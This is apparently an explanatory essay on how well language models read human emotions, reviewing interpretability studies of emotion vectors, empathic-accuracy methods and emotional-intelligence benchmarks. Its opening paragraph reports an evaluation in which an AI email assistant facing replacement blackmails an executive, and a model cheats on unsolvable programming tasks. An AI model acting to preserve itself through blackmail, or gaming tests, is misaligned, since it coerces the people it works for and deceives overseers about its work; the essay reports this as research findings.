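In the second kind of experiment, called steering, researchers add an emotion vector to the model's activations while it works. In one test, an AI email assistant learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of trials. Adding a little of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and adding "calm" lowered it to zero. On programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time when researchers strongly suppressed the "desperate" vector and about 70% of the time when they strongly boosted it. The vectors therefore affect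 what the model does, whether or not it feels anything.

These results concern the model's own conduct and can't show how well it reads other people, but one steering result is relevant to that question. A user claimed to paint disasters before they happened and was now scared to paint them. Without steering, the model politely explained how coincidences can look like predictions. With the "loving" vector added, it called the paintings "a profound gift of presence and love". The added warmth made the reply worse for someone frightened by a false belief.

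### Keeping people's feelings apart

A model that talks with Maria has to keep her feelings separate from the tone of its own reply. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages for which the two should differ, including one from a user who had put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency on a coworker's advice. They compared the emotion vectors' activity at the end of each message with their activity just before the reply, and found almost no relation (r = 0.11). The reply's emotional content correlated more strongly with activity just before the reply (r = 0.87) than with activity at the end of the user's message (r = 0.59). In all eight cases, the "loving" vector was more active just before the reply than at the end of the message.

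So the model doesn't simply mirror the user. But the low correlation shows only that the two readings differ, not that the first is right about the user. The sample was also small, at eight messages.

The researchers then tested whether the model can keep track of two people's emotions at once. They used 16 short texts in which two people felt different emotions and a later sentence mentioned both people again. Such a text might begin, "Maria is relieved but her brother is angry." When the text mentioned a person again, even just as "her", the vector for that person's emotion became active again in the later layers, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. The model had linked each emotion to the right person and could retrieve it, but it did not have to infer either emotion because the text had named both.

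Sofroniew and colleagues found that a model represents the current speaker's feelings separately from the other party's. They had the model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, each assigned a random emotion. They then derived one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other party's, and the two sets pointed in nearly unrelated directions. It made no difference who was the human and who was the assistant, and dialogues between two ordinary characters gave the same pattern. So while Maria types, the model represents her sadness much as it would represent the assistant's sadness during a reply. Once the reply begins, it represents her sadness with a different direction, because she is now the other party.

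To see what the "other speaker" vectors do, the researchers added them after a user had typed only "Hi, Claude." With the vector for a frightened other speaker, the model told the user "You're safe", and with the one for an angry other speaker, it apologised. Adding the vector for the present speaker's fear made the model plead for help. This looks like a mechanism for responding to another person's feelings, but a rough one. The vector for a surprised other speaker led the model to welcome the user to a luxury car dealership, and the vector for a nervous other speaker was most similar to those for the present speaker's impatience and grumpiness. Sofroniew and colleagues think these vectors partly encode how the speaker might react to the other's feelings. If so, an "other speaker" reading doesn't reflect only Maria's feelings.

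### Feelings that a person hides

People who conceal a feeling often deny it, and a model that took denials literally would misread them. For plain denials, the ordinary emotion vectors follow the literal meaning. At the emotion word, their activity is similar for "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion in the early layers, but by the late layers it has dropped to almost nothing for "not feeling". If Maria wrote that she was not sad, someone who looked only at the "sad" vector might conclude that she had told the truth.

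Sofroniew and colleagues found other vectors that respond to concealment. They generated dialogues in which a character feels one emotion and displays another, with 100 dialogues for each of the 210 possible pairs of 15 emotions. In one dialogue, Cameron has missed a promotion for the third time and is desperate about medical bills, but calmly tells a coworker that the colleague who got the job will do well. The researchers derived vectors for the concealed emotion from the model's activations during the lines of the character concealing it.

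In other documents, these vectors were active when people said "I am not angry" or "it's okay" despite having reason to be upset. They had little in common with the ordinary vectors for the same emotions. Steering confirmed the difference. When the text said that David was grieving for his grandmother, the model by default had him admit to feeling lost, but with the vector for concealed sadness added, it had him say, "I'm fine. I just need to be alone." Sofroniew and colleagues call these emotion deflection vectors because they represent not showing an emotion that the context suggests, rather than the emotion itself.

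This is the closest the study comes to what Maria's cousin noticed at the funeral. But the vectors for concealed positive emotions were harder to interpret, and the researchers could not explain why some deflection vectors also responded to warm praise. Maria also hides her feelings by joking and avoiding subjects, which an observer listening for "I'm fine" would miss.

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting sign of a character's mood, present at every token even while the character talks about something else. They trained a classifier, a formula that weighs the numbers in an activation, to choose among 15 emotions. On dialogues held back for testing, it identified hidden emotions 76% of the time, compared with 6.7% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 71% when characters expressed the emotion naturally, 76% when they wrote a story about someone with a different feeling, and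 83% when they discussed somebody else's feelings, but 39% when they talked about a neutral topic.

The 76% seems to reflect the classifier recovering an emotion already stated in the text, rather than the model inferring what someone is hiding. The researchers' instructions required each dialogue to open with a description of the scene that stated the character's real emotion, and required the character's lines to contain no hint of it. The emotion was therefore in the model's input before the character spoke. Maria's cousin had no such description to go on. Hidden emotions were also slightly easier to read than openly expressed ones, which is odd and suggests that the classifier may have used some quirk of the generated dialogues.

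Further evidence for this came when the researchers ran the classifier over a large body of natural documents. The passages that activated it most contained little recognisable emotion, and the activity was very weak throughout. The researchers concluded that the classifier had probably learned peculiarities of its training data, and they found no lasting record of a character's mood.

That doesn't mean the model forgets how Maria feels. Human moods persist, so that someone who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. A language model can do without such persistence because of a mechanism called attention, which lets it look back over the conversation each time it processes a token. Every earlier token has a key, which works like a label, and a value, which holds content. The current token produces a query. The better the query matches an earlier token's key, the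 more of that token's value the model adds to the current activation:

what the model retrieves = sum of (strength of match × value) over the earlier tokens

Suppose Maria mentions in her first message that she nursed her mother for six years, and forty messages later asks whether to sell the house. When the model processes the word "house", it can retrieve content directly from the first message, even if its activations haven't represented her sadness in between. A person might similarly keep all of a friend's letters and reread the relevant ones before answering.

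Sofroniew and colleagues consider this explanation likely but have not demonstrated it for moods. It fits the result about the two people, where each person's emotion reappeared when the text mentioned that person again. But they also acknowledge that the model might store moods in a form too complex for their classifier to detect. If attention is the explanation, the model depends on the right words still being in the text and on its attention query matching them. It would be more likely to miss something Maria only hinted at than something she had stated.

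### Do other models have the same structure?

Hollowell repeated the first part of the study on Gemma 2 27B, using 205,200 new stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main axis again matched human ratings of pleasantness, though a little less closely (r = 0.72). The match for arousal was about as close as in the original (r = 0.67), but only in late layers and with all 171 emotions included, so Hollowell does not count that result as replicated. This version of Gemma was trained only to predict text, with no post-training as an assistant, so the pattern doesn't depend on training the model to sound caring.

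van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, tested two much smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and had each of them write a set of stories. At the best layer, the match with pleasantness reached 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma. The match with arousal was weaker and depended on who had written the stories. It reached 0.45 with Gemma's stories but no more than 0.21 with those by Apertus, whichever model read them.

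Both replications concern the arrangement of the emotions, the part of the original study that word associations explain best. Hollowell found that much of this arrangement exists in the fixed vectors that Gemma assigns to tokens before any processing, although arousal mostly emerges later. Neither paper repeated the steering experiments or tested whether the models separate a user's feelings from the assistant's. For now, the evidence on those points comes from one model, studied by the company that built it.

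Since Claude wrote the stories, the vectors capture Claude's concept of each emotion. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) found a small set of emotion directions in language models that held up across eight real-world datasets in five languages, which is some evidence that such structure isn't peculiar to machine-written fiction. But Barenholtz's averaged word vectors also worked fairly well on comments written by people. Even when every comment containing an emotion word or a synonym was removed, they ranked a comment that expressed a given emotion above one that didn't about 80% of the time.

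More fundamentally, none of these experiments checked a model's reading against what a real person felt. Anthropic's collection of documents included real conversations, but nobody asked the people who wrote them how they felt. If Claude imagined bereaved carers as sadder and less resentful than they usually are, both its stories and the vectors would contain that mistake, and every test described above could still give good results.

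### Beliefs and implied meanings

Understanding Maria also takes theory of mind in the wider sense, including a grasp of what she believes and wants. It also takes pragmatic inference, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. When she says at the funeral that at least she can sleep through the night now, a listener has to decide whether she is joking, complaining or asking for sympathy. In people, the two abilities seem to rely partly on the same brain regions. If a language model used the same mechanisms for both, that would suggest it represents minds in a general way, rather than using a separate method for each kind of question.

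*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) looked for such overlap by giving 48 openly available models multiple-choice questions from 22 theory-of-mind datasets and 16 pragmatics datasets. Models that did well on one kind tended to do well on the other (r = 0.68). A model's theory-of-mind score predicted its pragmatics score better than its results on two tests of general language ability did, which suggests that the correlation isn't only due to some models being better at everything.

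They then used a method from brain imaging to look inside 20 of the models. In one item, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out, and the question is where he will look. A matching item is about an out-of-date printed bus schedule. Both involve information that has become false, but only the first involves somebody's belief. The researchers found the units (single numbers in the activations) that responded most differently to the two kinds of item, at most 1% of the model, and set them to zero. Accuracy on both theory-of-mind and pragmatics questions fell more than when they zeroed the same number of units that did not distinguish between the items.

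Tsvilodub and colleagues call this "suggestive evidence" of shared machinery, and some of their results don't fit the idea. They predicted that switching off the units would harm pragmatics more than general language ability, but the difference was too uncertain to confirm this. Switching off units located with items about irony and deceit, which seem closest to pragmatics, did not have the predicted effect. And switching off the theory-of-mind units did about as much damage to entity tracking, the ability to follow where objects are as a text describes them moving. The shared machinery may therefore be a general way of tracking changing facts, including Tom's outdated belief about his keys.

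That would still help a model talk with Maria, because to follow a conversation about the house, it would have to remember that she doesn't yet know her brother has called an estate agent. But remembering this would be far from working out that she opposes the sale because she needs to be needed.

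## What counts as the right answer about someone's inner life?

Anyone can check the answers to an arithmetic test, but it is harder to mark a test that asks what Maria felt when a friend told her that her mother was at peace. Suppose one candidate answers "grief", another "anger", and a third "guilt about being relieved". To mark them, the examiner needs an answer key, the standard that makes an answer about someone's inner life right or wrong. She could ask Maria, take the answer most people give, consult experts, or wait to see what Maria does. These can give different results, in which case a candidate's score depends on which one the examiner picked.

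The majority view is the easiest answer key to obtain. Suppose 100 people read about the funeral, and 60 answer "grief", 25 "anger" and 15 "guilt". If the examiner marks "grief" as correct, a system that gives that answer gets full marks and 40 people get none, even if Maria was angry. A system can therefore outscore the average person by knowing what people usually think, without knowing anything about Maria. This is fine for questions about convention, such as how a remark would strike most mourners, but it works badly for psychological depth, because most people will be wrong about someone whose feelings are unusual or well hidden.

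### Asking the person

For thoughts and feelings, the key more or less has to come from the person who has them, as Hodges, Kezer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links*. The psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues built the best-known measure of empathic accuracy on this idea in the early 1990s. It works as follows:

1. Two people have a conversation while a camera records them.
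2. Each watches the recording alone, stops it wherever she remembers having had a particular thought or feeling, and writes down what it was.
3. An observer watches the recording, which stops at the same points, and writes a guess each time. The observer can be the other person in the conversation or a stranger.
4. Independent judges compare each guess with the person's own note. They give 2 points for essentially the same content, 1 for similar content and 0 for different content.

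The score is a percentage:

empathic accuracy = points earned ÷ points possible × 100

Suppose Maria tells her cousin that the funeral went well, and later notes that she was thinking, "Nobody has asked how I'm sleeping." If the cousin guesses that Maria feels neglected, the judges might give her 1 point out of 2 for being partly right. If she guesses that Maria is glad the day is over, she gets 0. With 30 guesses the cousin could earn up to 60 points, so if she earns 15, her score is 25%. She could get that score with 15 partly right guesses and no exact ones, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of her guesses were right.

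People score low at guessing what others are thinking. In an interview with Adrian Bye (2011), Ickes put the average at about 20% for strangers and 30% for close friends, with married couples about the same as friends or a little higher. Someone who relies only on stereotypes and the general theme of the conversation gets about 5%, and hardly anyone gets above 60%. But couples don't always do better than strangers. In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, the men averaged 20% when guessing their partners' thoughts. Stueber (2025), in *Supplement to Empathy*, adds that accuracy tends to decline in long marriages and that people are poor judges of their own accuracy.

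A score also depends on the person being read. Observers do better with people who say what they are thinking, so Maria, who jokes and changes the subject, would lower anyone's score. A text-only chatbot misses less than one might think, because words help observers more than sight does. *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* (Hodges and Kezer, 2021) reviews earlier experiments in which observers who only heard a conversation did as well as those who also saw it. Those who read a transcript did worse, but still better than those who had the picture without intelligible speech.

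Stereotypes can also make guesses more accurate. Hodges and Kezer asked 326 White American students to guess the thoughts of nine men who had grown up in the Middle East. Stereotyped guesses were more accurate, not less as the researchers had expected, perhaps because the students' stereotypes were less negative than expected. A system could likewise score points by knowing what bereaved daughters tend to think. To check for this, its guesses about Maria could be scored against another bereaved daughter's notes. If the score hardly fell, the system would have shown little knowledge of Maria herself.

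*A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing* (2022) reported no known work on Ickes's approach in language-processing research. No study since appears to have tested a language model with the full procedure, which requires guessing particular thoughts. The closest is *Reading between the lines* (Oded, Rubin and colleagues, 2026), which gave GPT-4, Claude and Gemini transcripts of videos in which people told emotional stories from their own lives. The models inferred the speakers' emotional states at least as accurately as 127 students did, even though some of the students had watched the videos.

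That is a good result for the models, but inferring emotional states is an easier task than Ickes's. In another common method, the person turns a dial to show how good or bad she felt throughout a recording, and observers are scored on how closely their own dial readings follow hers. Hodges, Kezer and colleagues mention a study in which people's scores on this method and on Ickes's were uncorrelated. Someone can closely follow the rise and fall of Maria's mood without knowing that she is thinking about sleep.

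Treating the person's own report as the right answer also assumes that she tells the truth. Maria might leave out a thought she is ashamed of, or soften it. In *Comparing two types of perspective taking as strategies for detecting distress*, parents of children with cancer recorded their thoughts on a form with instructions meant to limit such self-censorship. But nobody can check how well those instructions work, because there is no record of the thoughts a person leaves out.

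### Marking models against writers' own words

In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) used self-reports on a much larger scale. They collected about 33,700 Reddit posts in which people named their own feelings, hid the emotion word in phrases such as "I feel ashamed", and asked 14 language models to supply it. The posts averaged 259 words and together contained 251 different emotion words. In one post, someone with no acting experience had won a film role and dreaded the director finding out. The hidden word was "afraid", so a model that answered "anxious" would have got it wrong.

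Because exact matching is strict, the researchers also translated each word into ten yes-or-no marks. Eight recorded whether people associate the word with a basic emotion, such as fear or joy, and two recorded whether it is positive or negative. "Angry" and "furious" get the same marks, so a model that confused them would still be scored as correct.

OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, was the best general-purpose model. It found the writer's exact word 31% of the time and got all ten marks right 39% of the time. These figures rose to 36% and 44% when the researchers first showed it four similar posts with their answers. Telling the models to think step by step did not improve their answers and made most of them worse. On a sample of 1,000 posts, GPT-4o did no better with the full text than with an extract about a quarter as long.

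It is hard to say how bad these results are, because nobody measured how often people could guess the missing words. Many errors were near misses, such as "grateful" for "thankful". RoBERTa, a small 2019 model trained to fill in missing words, found the exact word 32% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o did when given no examples. Few people would conclude that RoBERTa understands feelings better than GPT-4o. Exact matching seems to measure mainly how well a model predicts a writer's choice of words, which is only part of knowing what the writer felt.

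The researchers then took 213 posts on which GPT-4o and the writer disagreed, and asked three emotion experts which word fitted better, without telling them who had chosen each word. By majority vote, the experts preferred the model's word in 97 cases and the writer's in 89. They found both equally good in 5, and all three chose differently in the other 22. The experts' votes therefore put GPT-4o slightly ahead of the writers on a set of posts where it would score zero if the writers' words were the answer key.

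Shu and colleagues found that when the experts preferred the model's word, it was usually because it was more specific or fit the textbook definition of an emotion. When they preferred the writer's word, it tended to be because it fit the rest of the post. But the experts were unanimous on only 36% of the posts, and they knew nothing about the writers beyond the few hundred words in each post. Their preference for the model's answers shows that those answers were plausible, but it can't show that the writers had misnamed their own feelings.

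### What experts agree on

If experts often disagree, it makes little sense to treat one expert's opinion as the truth. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) instead measured how much experts agree with each other and used that as the standard for judging the other raters. They took 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Three communication experts, who also co-wrote the paper, rated the supportive replies, as did three language models and a large number of crowd workers (people paid online for small tasks).

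The ratings followed four frameworks, each a set of questions about a reply, with 50 conversations for each framework:

- Empathetic Dialogues has three questions, of which only one is directly about empathy.
- EPITOME, designed for mental health forums, asks whether a reply expresses warmth, explores the other person's experience and communicates an understanding of it.
- Perceived Empathy has nine questions, including how far the reply would make someone feel understood, validated or cared for.
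- Lend an Ear, the researchers' own framework, has six. They include bad habits, such as giving unwanted advice and turning the conversation to oneself.

To measure agreement, Kumar and colleagues used a statistic called weighted kappa:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

It squares the gap between two ratings, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table compares the experts with each other, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and with the crowd.

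| Question about the reply | Experts with each other | Experts and Gemini | Experts and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it give practical advice? | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Does it encourage the person to say more? | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Does it demonstrate understanding? | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Does it dismiss the person's emotions? | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Median of all 21 questions | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

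Gemini agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, and much better than the crowd did. The comparison slightly favours Gemini, because the researchers compared it with the middle rating of the three experts, which evens out individual quirks, but compared each expert with the others individually. Gemini also did poorly at recognising dismissive replies, which matters if a company wants to use a model to catch harmful replies.

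Experts agreed most about things one can point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice, and much less about whether a reply demonstrated understanding. The frameworks for judging understanding are not very reliable, and Matthew Groh, a co-author of the study, says in Kellogg Insight's *Can AI Help Humans with Empathy?* (2026) that models as judges are "only as reliable as the framework is".

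In the Perceived Empathy conversations, the people who had asked for support also rated how the replies made them feel, and one might expect their ratings to matter most. On the six questions that allowed a comparison, the experts hardly agreed with them (median kappa 0.11), while the crowd agreed somewhat better (0.33). Kumar and colleagues suspect that support-seekers and crowd workers both give generous ratings, which would make them look more alike than they are. Even if they are right, the experts' training didn't enable them to tell who had felt understood.

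Expert ratings of this kind measure how well a reply communicates empathy, not whether it is correct. Lend an Ear counts paraphrasing as demonstrating understanding, so a listener could paraphrase everything Maria said, get top marks, and still miss what she was hiding. Ratings also depend on who is judging. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), participants consistently rated their own empathic communication more favourably than language models rated it.

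### Waiting to see what the person does

Behaviour seems to be a firmer standard, because everyone can see whether Maria signs the papers for the house. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Verbal Indicators of Romantic Attraction?*, researchers had ChatGPT read conversations between speed daters and predict which pairs would exchange contact details. It did about as well as human judges with the same information. Its predictions also added information to the daters' own, which means it had picked up something the daters had missed.

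People can exchange phone numbers out of politeness, and a shy person can walk away from somebody she liked. Maria might agree to sell the house because she wants to be free of it, because she is too tired to argue, or because she hopes her brother will finally thank her. A system could correctly predict the sale and still be wrong about why she agreed to it. Behaviour also depends on things outside the person. If the buyer pulls out, the sale fails whatever Maria wanted.

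Prediction is a better test when it covers several decisions in which different motives would lead to different choices. Unlike the other answer keys, it doesn't rely on Maria knowing why she acts as she does.

### When people are wrong about themselves

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often don't know why they do things. In one of their experiments, 52 shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When the researchers asked whether position could have had an effect, nearly all of them denied it.

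In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words. For some, these included a pair such as "ocean" and "moon", chosen to bring to mind Tide, a brand of detergent. The students later had to name a detergent and give examples from other categories that had similar pairs. On average, the pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. Yet the students usually gave other reasons for their answers, such as that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

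Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain their behaviour, they often don't observe the cause. Instead, they pick a reason that seems plausible, using the same ideas about human behaviour that an outsider would use, so they are right only when the real cause happens to be a plausible one. In several studies, observers who had only heard about the situation gave much the same explanations as the people who had been in it.

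People's stated reasons can be wrong, which is a serious problem for anyone who grades a language model against them. A model learns from an enormous number of such explanations, so it should be good at producing the one a person would give. If a shopper mistakenly says she chose a garment because she liked the knit, a model that guesses the same reason gets full marks for a wrong answer.

The experiments don't discredit self-reports in general. Nisbett and Wilson doubted what people say about causes, but accepted that people know more than observers do about what they are attending to, what they feel and what they plan. If the shoppers looked at the stockings from left to right and the last pair really did seem softer, they reported their impression correctly and just didn't know what had produced it. So Maria's word is good evidence that she is relieved, but much weaker evidence that she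 opposes the sale because the market is poor.

The researchers could contradict the shoppers because they had used identical stockings, so quality could not explain the pattern. But the result is about the group. With four pairs, about a quarter of the shoppers would have picked the one on the right anyway, and the experiment doesn't show which of the shoppers who chose it were influenced by its position. Maria is one person with one house, so nobody can repeat her decision fifty times with the details changed.

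An observer who thinks that Maria opposes the sale because she needs to be needed has to look for events that this motive and her own explanation predict differently. One can express the strength of such evidence as a ratio:

strength of evidence = probability of the event if the observer is right ÷ probability of the event if Maria is right

Suppose a buyer offers Maria far more than the house was worth even in a good market. Perhaps there is a 20% chance that she refuses if the market is her real reason for not selling, and an 80% chance if she needs to be needed. Her refusal would then favour the observer's reading by four to one. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a refusal would be stronger evidence than any insight into her behaviour at the funeral, because both explanations fit that behaviour.

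We can use the same ratio to interpret a denial. If Maria doesn't have the motive, she will almost certainly deny it. If she has it but can't see it, she will probably deny it too, though she might stop and admit it. A denial is therefore slightly more likely if the observer is wrong, so it is weak evidence against the reading. Taking an angry denial as a sign that the reading is right, as some people do, is reasonable only if people who have a hidden motive deny it more angrily than people who are wrongly accused of one, and wrongly accused people can get very angry.

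One refusal wouldn't settle it, because Maria may instead be punishing her brother, or she may want to keep the only proof that those six years happened. The observer needs more events to tell these explanations apart. Suppose her niece has a baby and asks Maria to move in and help. Maria should then care less about the house if she needs to be needed, but just as much as before if the house is her proof.

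The observer should write such predictions down in advance, along with what would show the reading to be wrong. The predictions should be more accurate than those of a stranger who knows only how bereaved carers usually behave. It would also be best not to tell Maria about the reading, since hearing it might change how she sees the house. If enough of the predictions came true, it would be reasonable to believe the observer over Maria. But the evidence might still not distinguish "she needs to be needed" from "she is afraid of empty days", because both could lead her to do the same things. In that case, an examiner would not have enough evidence to mark one right and the other wrong.

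## How well do models do on emotional intelligence tests?

Most tests of emotional intelligence use questions about invented people, which avoids the problem of finding out what a real person feels. The tests are easy to mark because an invented person can't dispute the answer key and the story contains only what its author wrote. Researchers can also give language models the same questions that psychologists give people.

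In 1990 the psychologists Peter Salovey and John Mayer described emotional intelligence as an ability to keep track of feelings, tell them apart and use that information in thinking and acting. They later divided it into four branches. Perceiving emotions means noticing them, for instance in a face, a voice or a choice of words. Using emotions means letting them help one's thinking, for example by saving careful proofreading for a sober mood. Understanding emotions means knowing what causes them, how they blend and how they change. Managing emotions means influencing them, in oneself or in others. At the funeral, Maria's friend would need perception to notice that Maria's voice had tightened, understanding to see why, and management to decide whether to apologise at once or wait until the other guests had left.

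Here is an invented item of the kind that tests of understanding use:

> Maria's brother has promised to visit their mother on Sunday. An hour before he is due, he cancels for the third time that month. What is Maria most likely to feel? (a) surprise, (b) anger, (c) guilt, (d) relief, (e) pride

The expected answer is anger, because he let her down and could have avoided it. But if his visits always upset their mother, and Maria then spends the evening calming her, Maria might well be relieved. A friend who knew this and answered "relief" would get no marks, because the words "most likely" make the question about how people in general would feel. A test of managing emotions might use the same story with a question about what Maria should do next.

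Tests of this kind use problems instead of self-reports, which are especially unreliable from language models. In *Heartificial Intelligence*, Williams and Rosman (2025) gave models a self-report questionnaire about sharing other people's feelings. GPT-4o scored 14, while psychology students averaged about 45. That score is weak evidence of whether GPT-4o can work out what other people feel.

### Scores on the standard tests

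*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports the best-known result. Six models (ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3) took each of five published tests ten times in December 2024 and January 2025. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original validation studies, and every model beat the human average on every test.

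| Test | Task | Models | People | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | Match a situation to an emotion | 78% | 60% | 20% |
| GEMOK-Blends | Pick the two emotions that a longer story describes | 85% | 67% | 20% |
| STEM | Pick the most effective action for someone who is upset | 78% | 52% | 25% |
| GECo Management | Pick what you would do about another person's emotion at work | 75% | 45% | 20% |
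| GECo Regulation | Pick the two thoughts you would have in a bad moment at work | 86% | 56% | 50% |

The last column follows from the number of options and the scoring rules. On GECo Regulation, two of the four thoughts are helpful and two are harmful, and choosing one of each earns half a point. Picking at random would average 50%, so people did barely better than chance.

The wording of the question may explain part of this, because the test asks people what they would think. In one item, you finish a big project and your boss complains that you neglected your other work. The test gives credit for accepting that bosses are never fully satisfied, but not for deciding that yours is always unfair. Someone who broods may say so even while knowing that brooding doesn't help. A model doesn't have such habits and can simply choose the thoughts that sound healthiest, so the test may partly compare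 people's habits with models' knowledge.

A model's lead also depends on which people it is compared with. The Australian undergraduates in the STEU's validation sample averaged 60%. Williams and Rosman instead used published scores from psychology students, who averaged 71%. The best models scored 80% (GPT-4o), 73% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 71% (Gemini 1.5 Pro), so their lead over the psychology students ranged from zero to nine points.

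All five tests measure understanding or managing emotions, but not perceiving or using them, the other two branches of the four-branch model. Williams and Rosman tested perceiving by showing three models pictures of people's eyes and asking which of six emotions they expressed. GPT-4o got 83% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, compared with 67% for a group of master's students. Gemini 1.5 Pro recognised happiness only 6% of the time, although it had a perfect score on written stories about white lies and double bluffs, so doing well on written scenarios didn't guarantee that a model of that generation could read a face. Using emotions is even harder to test, because if a system has no moods, a test can only measure what it knows about other people's.

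### Tests written by ChatGPT

Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of the five tests. It first solved the original items, and the researchers gave it the correct answers to any it got wrong. It then wrote 105 new scenarios with answer options and keys. To check whether it had just reworded the originals, the researchers had 434 people compare the new scenarios with the original ones, who judged 88% of the new scenarios not very similar to any original.

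Another 467 people then each took one of the original tests and ChatGPT's version of it. They averaged 62% on the originals and 63% on ChatGPT's versions, but on some tests the two scores differed widely, and in opposite directions. People got 69% on a short form of the STEM and 93% on ChatGPT's version, which contained many very easy items. On GEMOK-Blends, they got 68% on the original and 47% on ChatGPT's version.

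People's scores on the two versions had an average correlation of 0.46, ranging from 0.27 for GEMOK-Blends to 0.74 for GECo Regulation. At the average correlation, the two versions shared about a fifth of the variation in scores (0.46² ≈ 0.21), which is low for two tests of the same ability. However, the items within most of these tests, including the originals, are only loosely related to each other, so even two versions written by psychologists might not agree closely.

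Writing an item for an emotional intelligence test requires knowing which reactions would tempt a reader and which one is best according to the theory. ChatGPT-4 had enough of this knowledge to produce a usable first draft, but Schlegel and colleagues still think test developers need to test such items on people and remove the bad ones.

Models tended to do better on the original items that people found easier (r = 0.46). The researchers suggest that people and models may use the same cues in the text. Another possible explanation is that a few items have debatable answer keys, which would make them hard for people and models alike.

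### Feelings behind polite words

Newer models did much worse on a harder test. In May 2026, Lv, Chen and colleagues introduced FACET, a set of 480 items in both English and Chinese, in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*. Three hundred of the items have a fixed answer, and the other 180 require the model to reply to someone who is upset. They gave the test to nine models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

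Some items contain a first-person account in which the speaker's emotion is fairly open. In the hidden-emotion items, the last line of a dialogue is not meant literally. For example, a wife who has found out that her husband secretly deletes his chats with an ex-girlfriend remarks that he and his ex are chatting so happily, and asks whether he would like her to keep out of the way. The answer key gives dissatisfaction and anger. The model must choose from 62 emotions, and only an exact match counts.

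All nine models did worse on hidden emotions than on open ones in both languages. In English, GPT-5 had the best score on open emotions, 60.28%, but got 31.94% on hidden ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score on hidden emotions, 38.33%.

In one test item, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature, talking only about seniority and saying nothing specific about the proposal. The junior colleague replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" The reply is worded as a request for help, but the junior colleague is using it to point out that the senior employee has nothing specific to offer, too politely for anyone to object. The correct label is "aversion/dissatisfaction", but most models answered "grievance". Lv and colleagues found the same pattern across models and in both languages, with models mistaking restrained resistance for passive hurt.

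The models went partly beyond the literal meaning, since a plain request for suggestions involves no grievance. They recognised that the junior colleague felt badly treated, but apparently not that the question was a way of fighting back. A listener who sees only hurt will offer comfort, while one who sees resistance will expect the junior colleague to press the point if the senior one gives a vague reply. Still, "grievance" and "dissatisfaction" overlap in ordinary English, and one person can feel both. Because the employee is fictional, the answer key rests on experts' judgement, and nobody can check it against what the employee felt.

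Models also made the opposite mistake of reading too much into what people said openly. On items about suicide risk, most models overestimated the danger when the signals conflicted. For example, when a user was frustrated with work but looking forward to a holiday, several models rated the risk as elevated because of isolated negative phrases.

### Why the two studies disagree

The much lower scores on FACET are more likely due to its items than to the age of its models, which were newer. Most of Schlegel and colleagues' scenarios state what happened in a few sentences, and the longest also describe racing hearts and wide smiles. A hidden-emotion item in FACET is several lines of dialogue between people who are being careful about what they say.

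The answer options also affect how hard a test is. In a list of five emotions, a test-taker can often rule out two or three at a glance. FACET's 62 labels include annoyance, irritability, frustration, resentment, dissatisfaction and grievance, and a near miss gets no credit.

*Quantifying the Affective Gap* (Obiuwevwi, Rechowicz and colleagues, 2026) also found low scores, using a longer list of 13 categories. In April 2026, three models sorted 1,000 sentences into these categories without seeing any examples first. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 39.9% right, GPT-5.4 38.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 38.0%, but the differences were not statistically significant. All three did well on desire and sarcasm and badly on love, confusion and shame. Sarcasm is a tone rather than an emotion, so a model could be marked wrong for naming the feeling behind a sarcastic remark.

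Accuracy hid a difference between these models, which appears in a measure called F1. For each emotion, precision is the share of a model's uses of the label that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for each emotion, so a rare emotion counts as much as a common one. Gemini's macro-F1 was 0.363 and Claude's was 0.159. Claude was right nearly as often overall, but its answers were skewed towards some emotions and it did badly on others. A system like that could have respectable overall accuracy and still be of little use to someone whose feelings are unusual.

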